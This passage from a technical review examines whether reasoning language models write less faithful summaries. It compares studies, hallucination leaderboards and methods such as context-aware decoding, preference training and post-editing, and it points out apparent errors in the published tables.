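| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 → 56.8 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 92.9 → 92.6 |

Zhou and colleagues' results table lists R1's overall faithfulness as 95.3, but R1's six scenario scores average 95.7, the figure given in their text.

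In all five pairs, the reasoning version's summaries were more complete and more concise. They were less faithful in four pairs and equally faithful in the fifth. Splitting the pairs by setting gives 30 comparisons, and the reasoning version was less faithful in 23, more faithful in four and equally faithful in three. In both meetings and customer service, it was less faithful in all five pairs. The 30 comparisons are not independent, since the same conversations recur across pairs, but the direction is fairly consistent.

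The losses are small next to the gains. An average conversation in the benchmark has about 15 key facts, and R1's summaries convey nearly two more of them than V3's. For every 20 facts in a summary, the average number of unsupported ones rises from 0.76 to 0.86. Many readers would accept that tradeoff. The tradeoff is worse for Qwen3-235B, where summaries convey about 1.4 more key facts but unsupported facts rise by 30%, from 0.94 to 1.22 in every 20.

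Zhou and colleagues conclude that large non-reasoning models are the safest choice where hallucinations matter most. Their matched pairs support this for DeepSeek and Qwen, but not as a general rule. GPT-5, a reasoning model, has the highest faithfulness score of the 28 models. The scores span 5.4 points, while the largest gap within a matched pair is 1.4, so the choice of model matters more than whether it reasons.

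### What a gap of half a point is worth

The checker is a bigger concern with these gaps than sampling error, because its balanced accuracy of 0.871 looks too low to detect a difference of half a point. Zhou and colleagues report that the difference between V3 and R1 is statistically significant (p < 0.01), which is plausible with tens of thousands of facts per model.

Suppose the checker accepts a share *a* of the supported facts and rejects a share *b* of the unsupported ones. If a model's true faithfulness is *f*, its measured faithfulness *m* is

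$$m = af + (1-b)(1-f)$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is

$$m_1 - m_2 = (a + b - 1)(f_1 - f_2)$$

Balanced accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/2, so the factor *a* + *b* − 1 is about 0.74. If the checker makes mistakes at the same rates for both models, it makes real gaps look smaller but doesn't create false ones. The true gap is then about 0.7 points for DeepSeek and 1.9 for Qwen3-235B.

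In the same figures, the checker rejects only about 4% of V3's facts in total, so it can't be wrongly rejecting much more than 4% of the supported ones. That puts *a* at 0.96 or above and *b* at 0.78 or below, so more than a fifth of unsupported facts probably pass as supported.

The checker's error rate may differ between models. If it wrongly rejected 2.0% of supported facts in V3's summaries and 2.5% in R1's, those errors alone would produce nearly the whole DeepSeek gap. This could easily happen if R1 rewords the source more, since a paraphrase is harder to verify than a near quotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 8,400 summaries with two other language models as checkers, and the rankings of the 28 models remained strongly correlated. But all three checkers may make more errors on paraphrases, and a stable ranking of 28 models doesn't guarantee that a half-point gap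 between two of them is real. Qwen3-235B's loss is harder to attribute to checker error, because the error rates would have to differ by almost three times as much.

### Reasoning models on dialogue

R1 rewords more than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on messenger chats, everyday spoken dialogues, Chinese customer service conversations and long meetings. In the chats, 70% of the words in R1's summaries did not occur in the source, against 66% for V3. In the meetings, the figures were 59% and 45%.

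The pairs were o1 and GPT-4o, R1 and V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Jin and colleagues assume that o1 and GPT-4o share a foundation, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Pair | Chats | Spoken dialogues | Customer service | Product meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 47.0 → 45.1 | 40.8 → 38.0 | 53.1 → 51.0 | 30.8 → 29.5 |
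| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 47.2 → 43.9 | 41.5 → 37.6 | 54.4 → 51.5 | 28.8 → 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 44.9 → 43.6 | 39.2 → 36.1 | 52.4 → 49.9 | 30.3 → 22.0 |

Reasoning models score lower in all 12 comparisons. The last column covers product meetings, the largest of three groups, because the rows for all meetings combined exactly repeat the committee meeting figures, which must be an error. The setup slightly favors GPT-4o. Except for the meetings, the prompts included 5 to 20 worked examples, and Jin and colleagues chose the number that worked best for that model.

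These results seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found R1's summaries much more complete than V3's, but the two studies measure different kinds of quality. Reference summaries of the chats average 20 words, while the models' summaries average 27 to 30. For the meetings, the references average 65 words and the models' summaries 162 to 312. Because the references are so short, a summary that covers more of the source can be less similar to them. Reasoning models may well produce fuller summaries that look less like an editor's, so whether they improve quality depends on whether a reader wants completeness or resemblance to an editor's summary.

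Jin and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are prone to factual inconsistencies, but their evidence is weak. They had three language models rank summaries of 100 chats for consistency, their term for faithfulness. V3 ranked above R1, and Qwen2.5 above QwQ, while GPT-4o and o1 ranked about equally. The judges were GPT-4o, V3 and Qwen2.5, the three non-reasoning models being compared, so each judge ranked its own summaries against those of other models. Jin and colleagues also instructed the judges to rank summaries by how well they matched the reference, which does not test faithfulness.

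One of the automatic scores, BARTScore, compares a summary with its source by measuring how probable each token is to a language model that has read the dialogue. On the chats, V3 averages −2.03 and R1 averages −2.40 (closer to zero is better), so tokens in R1's summaries are about 31% less probable on average. QwQ also scores below Qwen2.5, but o1 and GPT-4o score nearly the same on the spoken dialogues, at −2.05 and −2.06. Copied words are more probable than new ones, so R1's low score could reflect its rewording as much as any errors.

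Their worked example is unconvincing too. In a chat about a car accident, one speaker writes, "I tried to get to the Circle Mall". R1 repeats this in its reasoning, and Jin and colleagues highlight it as a possible hallucination, although the words are in the dialogue. R1's summary and the human reference both place the accident near the mall, which the dialogue doesn't quite state. R1's summary is wordier than V3's, but it is not clearly less faithful than the reference.

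Three language models scored R1's reasoning on the same 100 chats for relevance, logical validity, coherence, usefulness and depth. Relevance and validity mostly scored 4 or 5 out of 5. If errors in the reasoning passed into the summaries, better reasoning should have accompanied better summaries, but the correlations between the two were mostly weak and not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out errors passing into the summaries, because high scores leave little variation to correlate.

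### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked language models on summarization since 2023. In November 2025 it relaunched its leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, sports and technology. Vectara prompts models to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep within 20% of the passage's length. Its own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't affect its hallucination rate.

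Several well-known reasoning models had high rates of flagged summaries. HHEM flagged 13.6% of the summaries by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and more than 10% of those by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates.

The leaderboard doesn't compare matched models, so it supports the view that reasoning itself is the problem less strongly than it seems to. The DeepSeek model near the top is V3.2, which is newer than R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can also reason, and Zhou and colleagues tested it as a reasoning model. Vectara didn't state in its announcement whether that model's reasoning was on.

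The ranking also depends on the detector. Existing detectors have limitations, so Tamber and colleagues built a second leaderboard for Vectara around their model judge, FaithJudge. The leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summarization. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models.

| Model | Rate on the FaithJudge leaderboard |
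|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |

The three lowest rates belong to models that can reason, and R1 does better than GPT-4o. The two leaderboards use different tasks and test somewhat different models, so neither disproves the other. Together they leave it unclear whether reasoning models hallucinate more.

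Vectara has a commercial interest in high hallucination rates, and its announcement ends by recommending its own detector and corrector. That is a reason to be cautious about the overall rates, but this interest doesn't obviously favor non-reasoning models over reasoning ones. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether flagged summaries contain errors.

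### Why GPT-5 ranks first in some tests

The studies appear to disagree widely about GPT-5. Yuan and Zhang recommend it when strict factual consistency is required, Zhou and colleagues find that it brings "no meaningful improvement" in faithfulness, and Vectara lists it among the reasoning models with hallucination rates above 10%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. On AlignScore, GPT-5 scores well above Yuan and Zhang's eight explicit strategies but barely above GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt. The o1 and o3 models score below that baseline on both AlignScore and SummaC. These results are much closer to Zhou and colleagues' findings than Yuan and Zhang's recommendation suggests.

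| Study and measure | Baseline | Baseline score | GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zhang, AlignScore | GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Yuan and Zhang, SummaC | GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Yuan and Zhang, human rating out of 5 | GPT-4.1 | 4.22 | 4.42 |
| Zhou and colleagues, % of facts supported | GPT-4.1 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, % of facts supported | GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.4 |

In every row, GPT-5 matches or slightly exceeds its baseline. Zhou and colleagues reach a negative conclusion because they compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which is more faithful than GPT-4.1 on their conversations. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 also differs from both older models in other ways.

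Adding two worked examples to the prompt widens GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 on AlignScore to 12 points, mostly because GPT-4.1's score falls by 15 points while GPT-5's falls by 3. On SummaC, the lead is still less than one point.

The difference in faithfulness also depends on the type of document. The two doctoral students in Yuan and Zhang's study rated GPT-5 as more faithful than plain GPT-4.1 on scientific papers (4.50 against 4.15) and tables (4.30 against 3.90), but less faithful on how-to articles (4.45 against 4.60). They also found GPT-5 much more complete and much less concise. Zhou and colleagues score GPT-5 as more concise than GPT-4.1 (80.5% against 74.0%), because a long summary can do well on their sentence-based measure if most of its sentences contain something important.

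Vectara reports the share of summaries that contain a hallucination, rather than the share of facts that are unsupported. If each summary had 22 facts, GPT-5's 3.6% rate of unsupported facts could affect anywhere from about 4% to 79% of summaries, depending on how the errors cluster. Vectara's figure of more than 10% can fit within that range. The difference in units doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5 ranks first among the models Zhou and colleagues tested but does poorly on Vectara's leaderboard. GPT-5 may have particular trouble with Vectara's documents, which include technical manuals, or HHEM may penalize its style.

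### One model with different amounts of reasoning

Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high on how-to articles, scientific papers and scientific tables. Using a single model avoided comparing models with different training. Faithfulness fell consistently, steeply on AlignScore and more mildly on SummaC, while ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure similarity to reference summaries, stayed about the same. This is the best direct evidence that longer reasoning makes summaries less faithful. It also counts against a trade-off, since similarity to the references did not improve.

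They then ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with the plain prompt and a thinking budget of 0, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The results below are out of 100.

| Documents | Measure | No thinking | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | SummaC | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| News stories | AlignScore | 49.2 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| Scientific papers | SummaC | 48.3 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 87.8 | 97.6 | 74.7 |
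| Scientific tables | SummaC | 30.7 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Scientific tables | AlignScore | 98.9 | 99.4 | 98.7 |

Gemini's results don't repeat the steady decline. AlignScore is highest with a thinking budget of 256 tokens for all three kinds of document, so on that measure a little thinking improves faithfulness and more thinking removes some or all of the gain. SummaC shows no such pattern. On the scientific papers, raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens lowers AlignScore by 23 points but raises SummaC by almost 6.

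With long reasoning, AlignScore falls sharply for summaries of scientific papers, but SummaC rises. ROUGE fell from 22.8 to 19.5 at the largest reasoning budget, so the summaries did change, but a person would have to check them against the papers to tell whether they became less accurate. There is less doubt about GPT-5 because both of its faithfulness scores fell, though most of the evidence for a large drop comes from AlignScore.

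The comparisons between models are also poor evidence about length. Zhou and colleagues found that models which think longer are not reliably more complete or more faithful. GPT-5-nano used the most thinking tokens of any model but had mediocre faithfulness, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better and used far fewer thinking tokens than some competitors. GPT-5-nano is also the smallest of the three, and small models tend to be less faithful anyway.

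GLM-4.6 is a slightly better test because its reasoning is longer for simple conversations than for complex ones. If longer reasoning reduced faithfulness, the model should lose the most faithfulness on the simple ones. Its largest loss is on daily-life conversations (0.8 points), but it loses more on meetings (0.5) than on customer service conversations (0.4), which are much simpler.

### Tests on other tasks

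The newest models in the summarization studies above date from 2025. Two 2026 benchmarks compare reasoning settings on other tasks, and both suggest that the cause is more specific than "longer reasoning".

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models gave made-up answers more often overall than non-reasoning models, although they were better at declining when asked directly whether something existed. But a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium setting than at its low one. If the same is true of summarization, the loss of faithfulness comes from how developers train reasoning models, and turning down the reasoning setting would not remove it. However, these questions test a model's knowledge from training, whereas a summarizer is given the source text.

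*HalluWorld* (2026) is closer to summarization because the model receives a context that settles some of the answers. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. Perceptual questions have answers in the context, while causal questions require the model to work out what would happen next. The table shows how often the models hallucinated answers.

| Model | Question type | Without thinking | With thinking |
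|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perceptual | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Causal | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Perceptual | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Causal | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Thinking cut errors on perceptual questions by more than half but made causal errors about a quarter more common. *HalluWorld* proposes that extra reasoning helps a model find what is there but gives it more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps when it has to predict.

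Most of a summary resembles the perceptual questions. Reporting that the Harwick bridge will close on 1 May only requires careful reading, so reasoning should help. Adding that the diverted buses will cause delays on Station Road requires a prediction that isn't in the story. If the same pattern holds for summaries, the effect of reasoning will depend on how much a source leads the model to add unstated causes, motives or consequences.

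## The case that one method can improve both

If a summary of the Harwick bridge story leaves out the September reopening, adding it makes the summary more complete and no less faithful. Changing a mistaken "June" to "May" corrects an error without removing content. On this view, quality and faithfulness conflict only under particular methods, such as having a model follow its own plan, and a method that aims at both can improve both.

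A summarizer that ignores much of the source can improve in every respect at once, but this is weak evidence that a strong summarizer could do the same. The studies also measure quality differently, either as completeness and conciseness or as similarity to a reference.

### Revising with feedback on three properties

*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) revises finished summaries in two stages. In the first, a language model checks each summary sentence against the source and matches the sentences to a list of key facts. The resulting feedback identifies sentences the source doesn't support, key facts missing from the summary, and sentences that convey no key fact.

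A second model then receives the source, the summary and all the feedback, reasons about them, and writes a revision. It can reject feedback that looks wrong, and it can backtrack if fixing one property would damage another. For example, replacing "June" and "rust" is better than deleting the near copy's only sentence, which would also remove the news that the bridge is closing.

Yun and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reason this way by imitating QwQ-32B, a reasoning model four times its size. QwQ revised summaries from 13 systems, using the best available summary of each document as a guide. The researchers kept about 7,700 revisions that their evaluator scored as fully faithful and better than the original on all three properties, so no training example sacrificed one property for another.

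The table shows the results in percent. Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the revisions, and only the ReFeed version had the extra training.

| Feedback given | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three in turn, separate sessions | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 |
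| All three in turn, one conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| All three at once, with training (ReFeed) | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

Yun and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that targeting one property compromises the others. Targeting conciseness did lower completeness by 2.2 points, and two earlier systems that correct only faithfulness, ACUEval and DCR, lowered it by 2.6 and 3.6 points. But feedback on completeness alone raised faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and feedback on faithfulness alone lowered completeness by only half a point, which could be chance.

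The untrained model achieved three quarters of ReFeed's average gain when given all the feedback in one prompt. An explicit prompt can therefore raise both quality and faithfulness scores, at least for summaries as weak as these.

None of the three scores adjusts for length, however, and all of them can rise when a summary grows. Faithfulness here is the share of sentences that the source supports. If that share is *f*, and the summary grows by a fraction *g* made up entirely of supported sentences, the new share is

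$$\frac{f+g}{1+g}$$

Adding one supported sentence for every eight existing ones would raise faithfulness from 78.0% to 80.4% without correcting any errors. If the new sentences also conveyed key facts, conciseness would rise from 76.4% to 79.0%. Completeness-only feedback produced exactly these scores. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that this feedback could have improved faithfulness without any corrections.

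ReFeed's gain is harder to explain by added sentences alone. Three postgraduate students checked revisions for 15% of the documents and found that faithfulness scores rose from 77.4% to 87.3%. For added sentences alone to produce that rise, the summaries would have to grow by 78% with no new errors. The students also found gains of 11 points in completeness and 8 in conciseness, though they agreed only moderately about which sentences contained errors.

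The human ratings matter because the automatic scores aren't independent of the feedback. The same evaluation method produced both, with GPT-4o as the scoring model. When Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring instead, ReFeed's gain in faithfulness shrank from 4.7 points to 2.0, and completeness-only feedback no longer improved faithfulness.

Like ReFeed, iterative refinement revises a draft using feedback, but it lowered GPT-4.1's AlignScore by twelve points in Yuan and Zhang's test. In that test, the model reviewed its own drafts, which were already strong. ReFeed's feedback lists specific faults, and more than a fifth of the sentences in the drafts it revised were unsupported.

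ReFeed needs several calls to produce the feedback and one long call to revise. The revision took 40 seconds on two graphics processors, compared with 197 seconds for QwQ, which scored only slightly higher.

### Changing how much the model relies on the source

A model writing a summary draws on both the source and what it learned in training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding to reduce the influence of this prior knowledge without retraining the model.

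At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, once with the source and once without it, and subtracts part of the second set of scores. If *X* is the source, *Q* the prompt and *ℓ* the logits given the text written so far, the next token comes from

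$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(X,Q) - \alpha\,\ell(Q)\big]$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries.

Suppose a model has written "The bridge will close in". With the story in its input, it gives "June" a logit of 2.2 and "May" 2.0, so ordinary decoding favors "June". Without the story, "June" still gets 2.0, but "May" gets only 1.0. With *α* at 0.5, "June" gets 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.3 and "May" gets 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5, so "May" becomes more likely.

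The method raised both ROUGE-L and FactKB, an automatic faithfulness score, for all eight models that Shi and colleagues tested on two news datasets. With LLaMA 30B on CNN and Daily Mail stories, ROUGE-L rose from 25.8 to 31.8 and FactKB from 76.8 to 87.8.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, extended the idea. Their method adds a third run of the model, in which it sees only *S*, about ten sentences that a separate model has picked out as important. It also replaces the fixed *α* with weights that change at every token *t*:

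$$\text{softmax}\big\{(1+a_t)\,[\,b_t\,\ell(X,Q) + c_t\,\ell(S,Q)\,] - a_t\,\ell(Q)\big\}, \qquad b_t + c_t = 1$$

All three weights lie between 0 and 1. A small network outside the language model sets them, so it could subtract more prior knowledge when the next word is a date than when it is "the". Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, with the sum of the ROUGE and FactKB scores as the reward, and left the language model unchanged.

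They tested four language models. The table gives results for the oldest, GPT-Neo, and the newest, Mistral 7B. Each cell gives them for ordinary decoding, context-aware decoding and SARA, in that order.

| Documents | Model | ROUGE-L | FactKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | GPT-Neo | 26.3 → 30.7 → 31.7 | 70.5 → 83.6 → 85.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Mistral | 34.0 → 34.2 → 34.6 | 90.4 → 92.3 → 92.4 |
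| New York Times | GPT-Neo | 22.3 → 26.7 → 27.0 | 57.9 → 70.5 → 73.3 |
| New York Times | Mistral | 31.8 → 33.2 → 33.5 | 84.0 → 87.7 → 87.8 |
| WikiHow | GPT-Neo | 19.5 → 21.3 → 21.5 | 64.9 → 76.0 → 77.5 |
| WikiHow | Mistral | 23.3 → 23.5 → 24.1 | 69.9 → 78.0 → 77.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from context-aware decoding, and SARA adds a little. The gains are much larger for GPT-Neo than for Mistral, which was trained to follow instructions. A model that makes little use of the source scores badly on both measures, so making it use the source more improves both. Models that already use the source well have less room to improve.

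Context-aware decoding produced a small trade-off with LLaMA 2 on WikiHow, raising FactKB by 1.3 points but lowering ROUGE-L by 0.3. SARA raised FactKB further and returned ROUGE-L to its starting value.

The choice of reward also involved some trade-off between ROUGE-L and FactKB scores. With GPT-Neo on the CNN and Daily Mail stories, training on ROUGE alone gave 31.7 for ROUGE-L and 84.6 for FactKB, while training on FactKB alone gave 30.7 and 85.4. Rewarding both gave 31.7 and 85.2, which matched the best ROUGE-L score and nearly matched the best FactKB score. But a fixed set of weights reached 31.5 and 84.6, so changing the weights at every token contributed little.

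SARA's training reward uses the same two scores as its evaluation, so gains on them are unsurprising. As a further check, GPT-4 ranked the summaries GPT-Neo produced under the three methods. It placed SARA first for quality on 50% to 56% of documents, depending on the dataset, and first for faithfulness on 53% to 60%. This check is not fully independent either, because GPT-4 gave both rankings in one answer and was given the reference summary.

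Length is less of a concern here because all the methods had the same limits, such as 30 to 70 new tokens for CNN and Daily Mail stories, and none could gain much by writing more. The main drawback is the extra time. With GPT-Neo, context-aware decoding took 25% longer than ordinary decoding, and SARA took 67% longer. Both methods also need the logits for every possible next token, which companies selling access to their models usually don't provide.

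### Training on faithfulness

Training can replace the extra prompting, so a short instruction is enough when someone uses the model. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, collected summaries from 13 models and had Llama 3 70B score them for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They formed 92,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse summary of the same document. They then trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better summary more probable relative to the worse one.

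The choice of which summary counts as better determined whether the properties conflicted.

| Basis for choosing the better summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Faithfulness | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Completeness | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 |
| Conciseness | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 |
| Average of all three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

Training for completeness alone lowered faithfulness by 1.8 points, whereas training on the average of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness raised all three scores. Human ratings of 70 summaries per system also rose, from 90.2% to 98.0% for faithfulness, from 63.6% to 69.7% for completeness and from 78.4% to 95.9% for conciseness. The human ratings matter because the automatic scores came from the same kind of evaluation that had selected the training pairs.

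The model's abstractiveness barely changed, from 69.6% to 69.1%, so it didn't become more faithful by copying. Song and colleagues did not fix the length of the summaries, but padding is also unlikely to explain the result. The automatic conciseness score rose by 21 points and the completeness score by 3, so the model probably dropped unnecessary sentences.

They also trained the same model on the same feedback with KTO, a method that learns from summaries individually marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The average of the three scores was almost as high as with DPO (73.0% against 73.5%), but faithfulness fell to 80.9%, below its level before training, while conciseness rose to 78.8%. This is some of the best evidence that the conflict depends on the method. It is also a reason not to rely on an average, since a gain in another score can offset a loss of faithfulness.

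This approach takes a lot of work to set up, with 125,000 scored summaries, but using the trained model takes only one call. The first 13,000 pairs produced nearly three quarters of the average gain.

Rewarding faithfulness alone gives a less favorable result. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained four models on pairs of very similar summaries. They kept only pairs in which the same summary scored higher on two automatic faithfulness metrics, one of them SummaC. They then used AlignScore, which was not used in training, to test the models on one-sentence summaries of news stories and Reddit posts.

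In all eight combinations of model and dataset, AlignScore rose by 0.7 to 24.7 points and ROUGE-L fell by 0.5 to 4.5 points. A version of ChatGPT, asked to judge overall quality, preferred the summaries from before this training in seven of the eight. Those summaries had more detail. The newly trained models wrote more generally and left out details they might get wrong, so some of the improvement in faithfulness came from saying less. Ye and colleagues consider the loss of ROUGE acceptable, partly because some reference summaries themselves contain hallucinations.

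*MaxIM* (2026) describes a model that updates a summary as a conversation or document grows. Rewarding the model for consistency improved both consistency and usefulness. Without that reward, contradictions in conversations rose from 4.27% to 6.48%, and accuracy on a test with scientific papers fell from 66.4% to 51.5%.

Rewards can also control length directly. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's history so that a second model can reconstruct missing parts of it. The reward combines the accuracy and completeness of the reconstruction, *Q*, with a penalty for the length of the summary, |*S*|:

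$$R = Q - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

Here *λ* sets the size of the penalty and *L*<sub>max</sub> is a maximum length. Without the penalty, the model could earn a high reward by keeping most of the original text.

### Correcting claims after drafting

Another option is to leave the summarizer unchanged and correct its output, most simply by deleting sentences. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), every summary sentence cites passages in the sources. A checker tests whether those passages support the sentence as a whole and each atomic fact in it, which catches an unsupported clause at the end of an otherwise accurate sentence. The system tries to repair any sentence that fails and deletes it if the repair also fails. The cited summarization that Yuan and Zhang tested on GPT-4.1 attached citations but had no such step. Deleting a sentence also removes anything correct in it, so this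 safeguard can make the summary less complete.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises summaries to restore missing content as well as correct errors. The system writes questions about the source and lists those that can't be answered from the summary. It also writes questions about the summary's claims and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. A model then revises the summary using both sets of results. Coverage scores rose by up to 83.72% and consistency scores by up to 47.42%, but the largest gains were on summaries that started out poor. The scores also come from the same question-and-answer method that guided the revision.

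Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) provide a more independent test in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, because none of their evaluation scores guided the editing. A language model rates a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 5, the same model, in a new session, finds an unsupported passage, identifies the type of error and rewrites the summary. The cycle repeats for up to five rounds.

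The table shows results with Llama 3.3 70B on news summaries that people had also corrected. QAFactEval and DAE are automatic faithfulness scores.

| Version | QAFactEval | DAE | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 1.92 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Edited by the model | 2.67 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Edited by people | 2.55 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The model's edits made the summaries more faithful but lowered their ROUGE scores, which measure how closely the wording matches the references. Human edits lowered ROUGE even more. Since the people were correcting factual errors, they probably didn't make the summaries worse, so a drop in ROUGE doesn't necessarily show a loss of quality. More likely, ROUGE fell because some of the references contain unsupported claims, or because the original summaries came from older systems trained to imitate the references' wording.

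In this study, asking another model, Mixtral 8x7B, to find the faulty passage before editing raised the QAFactEval score from 2.55 to 2.71. The passages it found poorly matched those marked by human annotators, but giving it the annotators' passages instead produced similar results, so a mistaken intermediate step doesn't always damage the final summary.

The editing prompt kept the number of sentences fixed, which limited any gain from added length. Each round takes two calls, one to rate and one to edit, so a difficult summary can need about ten calls. Using one model for both jobs is also risky. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model checking its own text may repeat the bias that caused the error. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem because their drafts came from other systems, but they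 did not test whether a current model could improve its own summaries in the same way.

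## Do the measurements show a loss of faithfulness?

The measurements show at most a small loss of faithfulness. In Yuan and Zhang's zero-shot averages, the plain prompt scores 5 to 12 AlignScore points higher than the eight explicit strategies. Nearly four fifths of that lead comes from one dataset of 100 scientific papers, where the scores are hard to believe. Averaged over the other seven datasets, the lead is 1 to 4 points.

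Yuan and Zhang did not report those last two figures, which are calculated from the published tables. The word "recalculated" marks every such figure or table below.

### Fluency or similarity to a reference

In the first version of their abstract, Yuan and Zhang wrote that explicit strategies "tend to improve fluency at the expense of factual grounding". In the published version, they wrote that these strategies "often improve reference-based quality, but may weaken factual grounding". The new wording fits the study better because they measured similarity to reference summaries, not fluency.

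The study has no fluency score. Its closest measure gives weight to coherence, but self-consistency uses it only to choose among candidate summaries. The study contains no evidence on whether explicit prompts make summaries read better, though readers who know it from its first abstract may believe they do.

The published abstract is also more cautious about faithfulness, with "may weaken" in place of a flat statement. The tables justify that caution.

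### Scores under the wrong labels

The zero-shot faithfulness table has a SummaC and an AlignScore column for each dataset, labeled in this order: CNN/DM (news stories), SAMSum (chats), Reddit, WikiHow (how-to articles), arXiv (scientific papers), Multi-News (groups of news articles), BookSum (novels) and SciGen (scientific tables). Four of the twelve rows (chain of thought, question-answer guided, extract-then-abstract and o1) fit these labels. The other eight make sense only if their scores are in alphabetical order by dataset name.

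The table below shows the AlignScores of two of those eight systems in the order they appear. The last two columns give the chain-of-thought score for the dataset that each labeling implies.

| Printed label | Alphabetical label | Plain prompt | Self-consistency | Chain of thought, printed label | Chain of thought, alphabetical label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | arXiv | 83.5 | 6.4 | 42.7 | 7.5 |
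| SAMSum | BookSum | 72.4 | 67.1 | 86.6 | 67.0 |
| Reddit | CNN/DM | 45.6 | 40.4 | 49.9 | 42.7 |
| WikiHow | Multi-News | 40.7 | 39.7 | 94.2 | 39.8 |
| arXiv | Reddit | 56.3 | 53.1 | 7.5 | 49.9 |
| Multi-News | SAMSum | 86.8 | 88.8 | 39.8 | 86.6 |
| BookSum | SciGen | 98.4 | 95.9 | 67.0 | 99.5 |
| SciGen | WikiHow | 93.8 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 94.2 |

Self-consistency and chain of thought differ by an average of 31.7 points per dataset with the printed labels (recalculated) and by 2.2 with the alphabetical labels. The smaller difference is far more plausible because both systems use GPT-4.1 on the same documents. With the alphabetical labels, the plain prompt's scores are also close to chain of thought's, except on the scientific papers.

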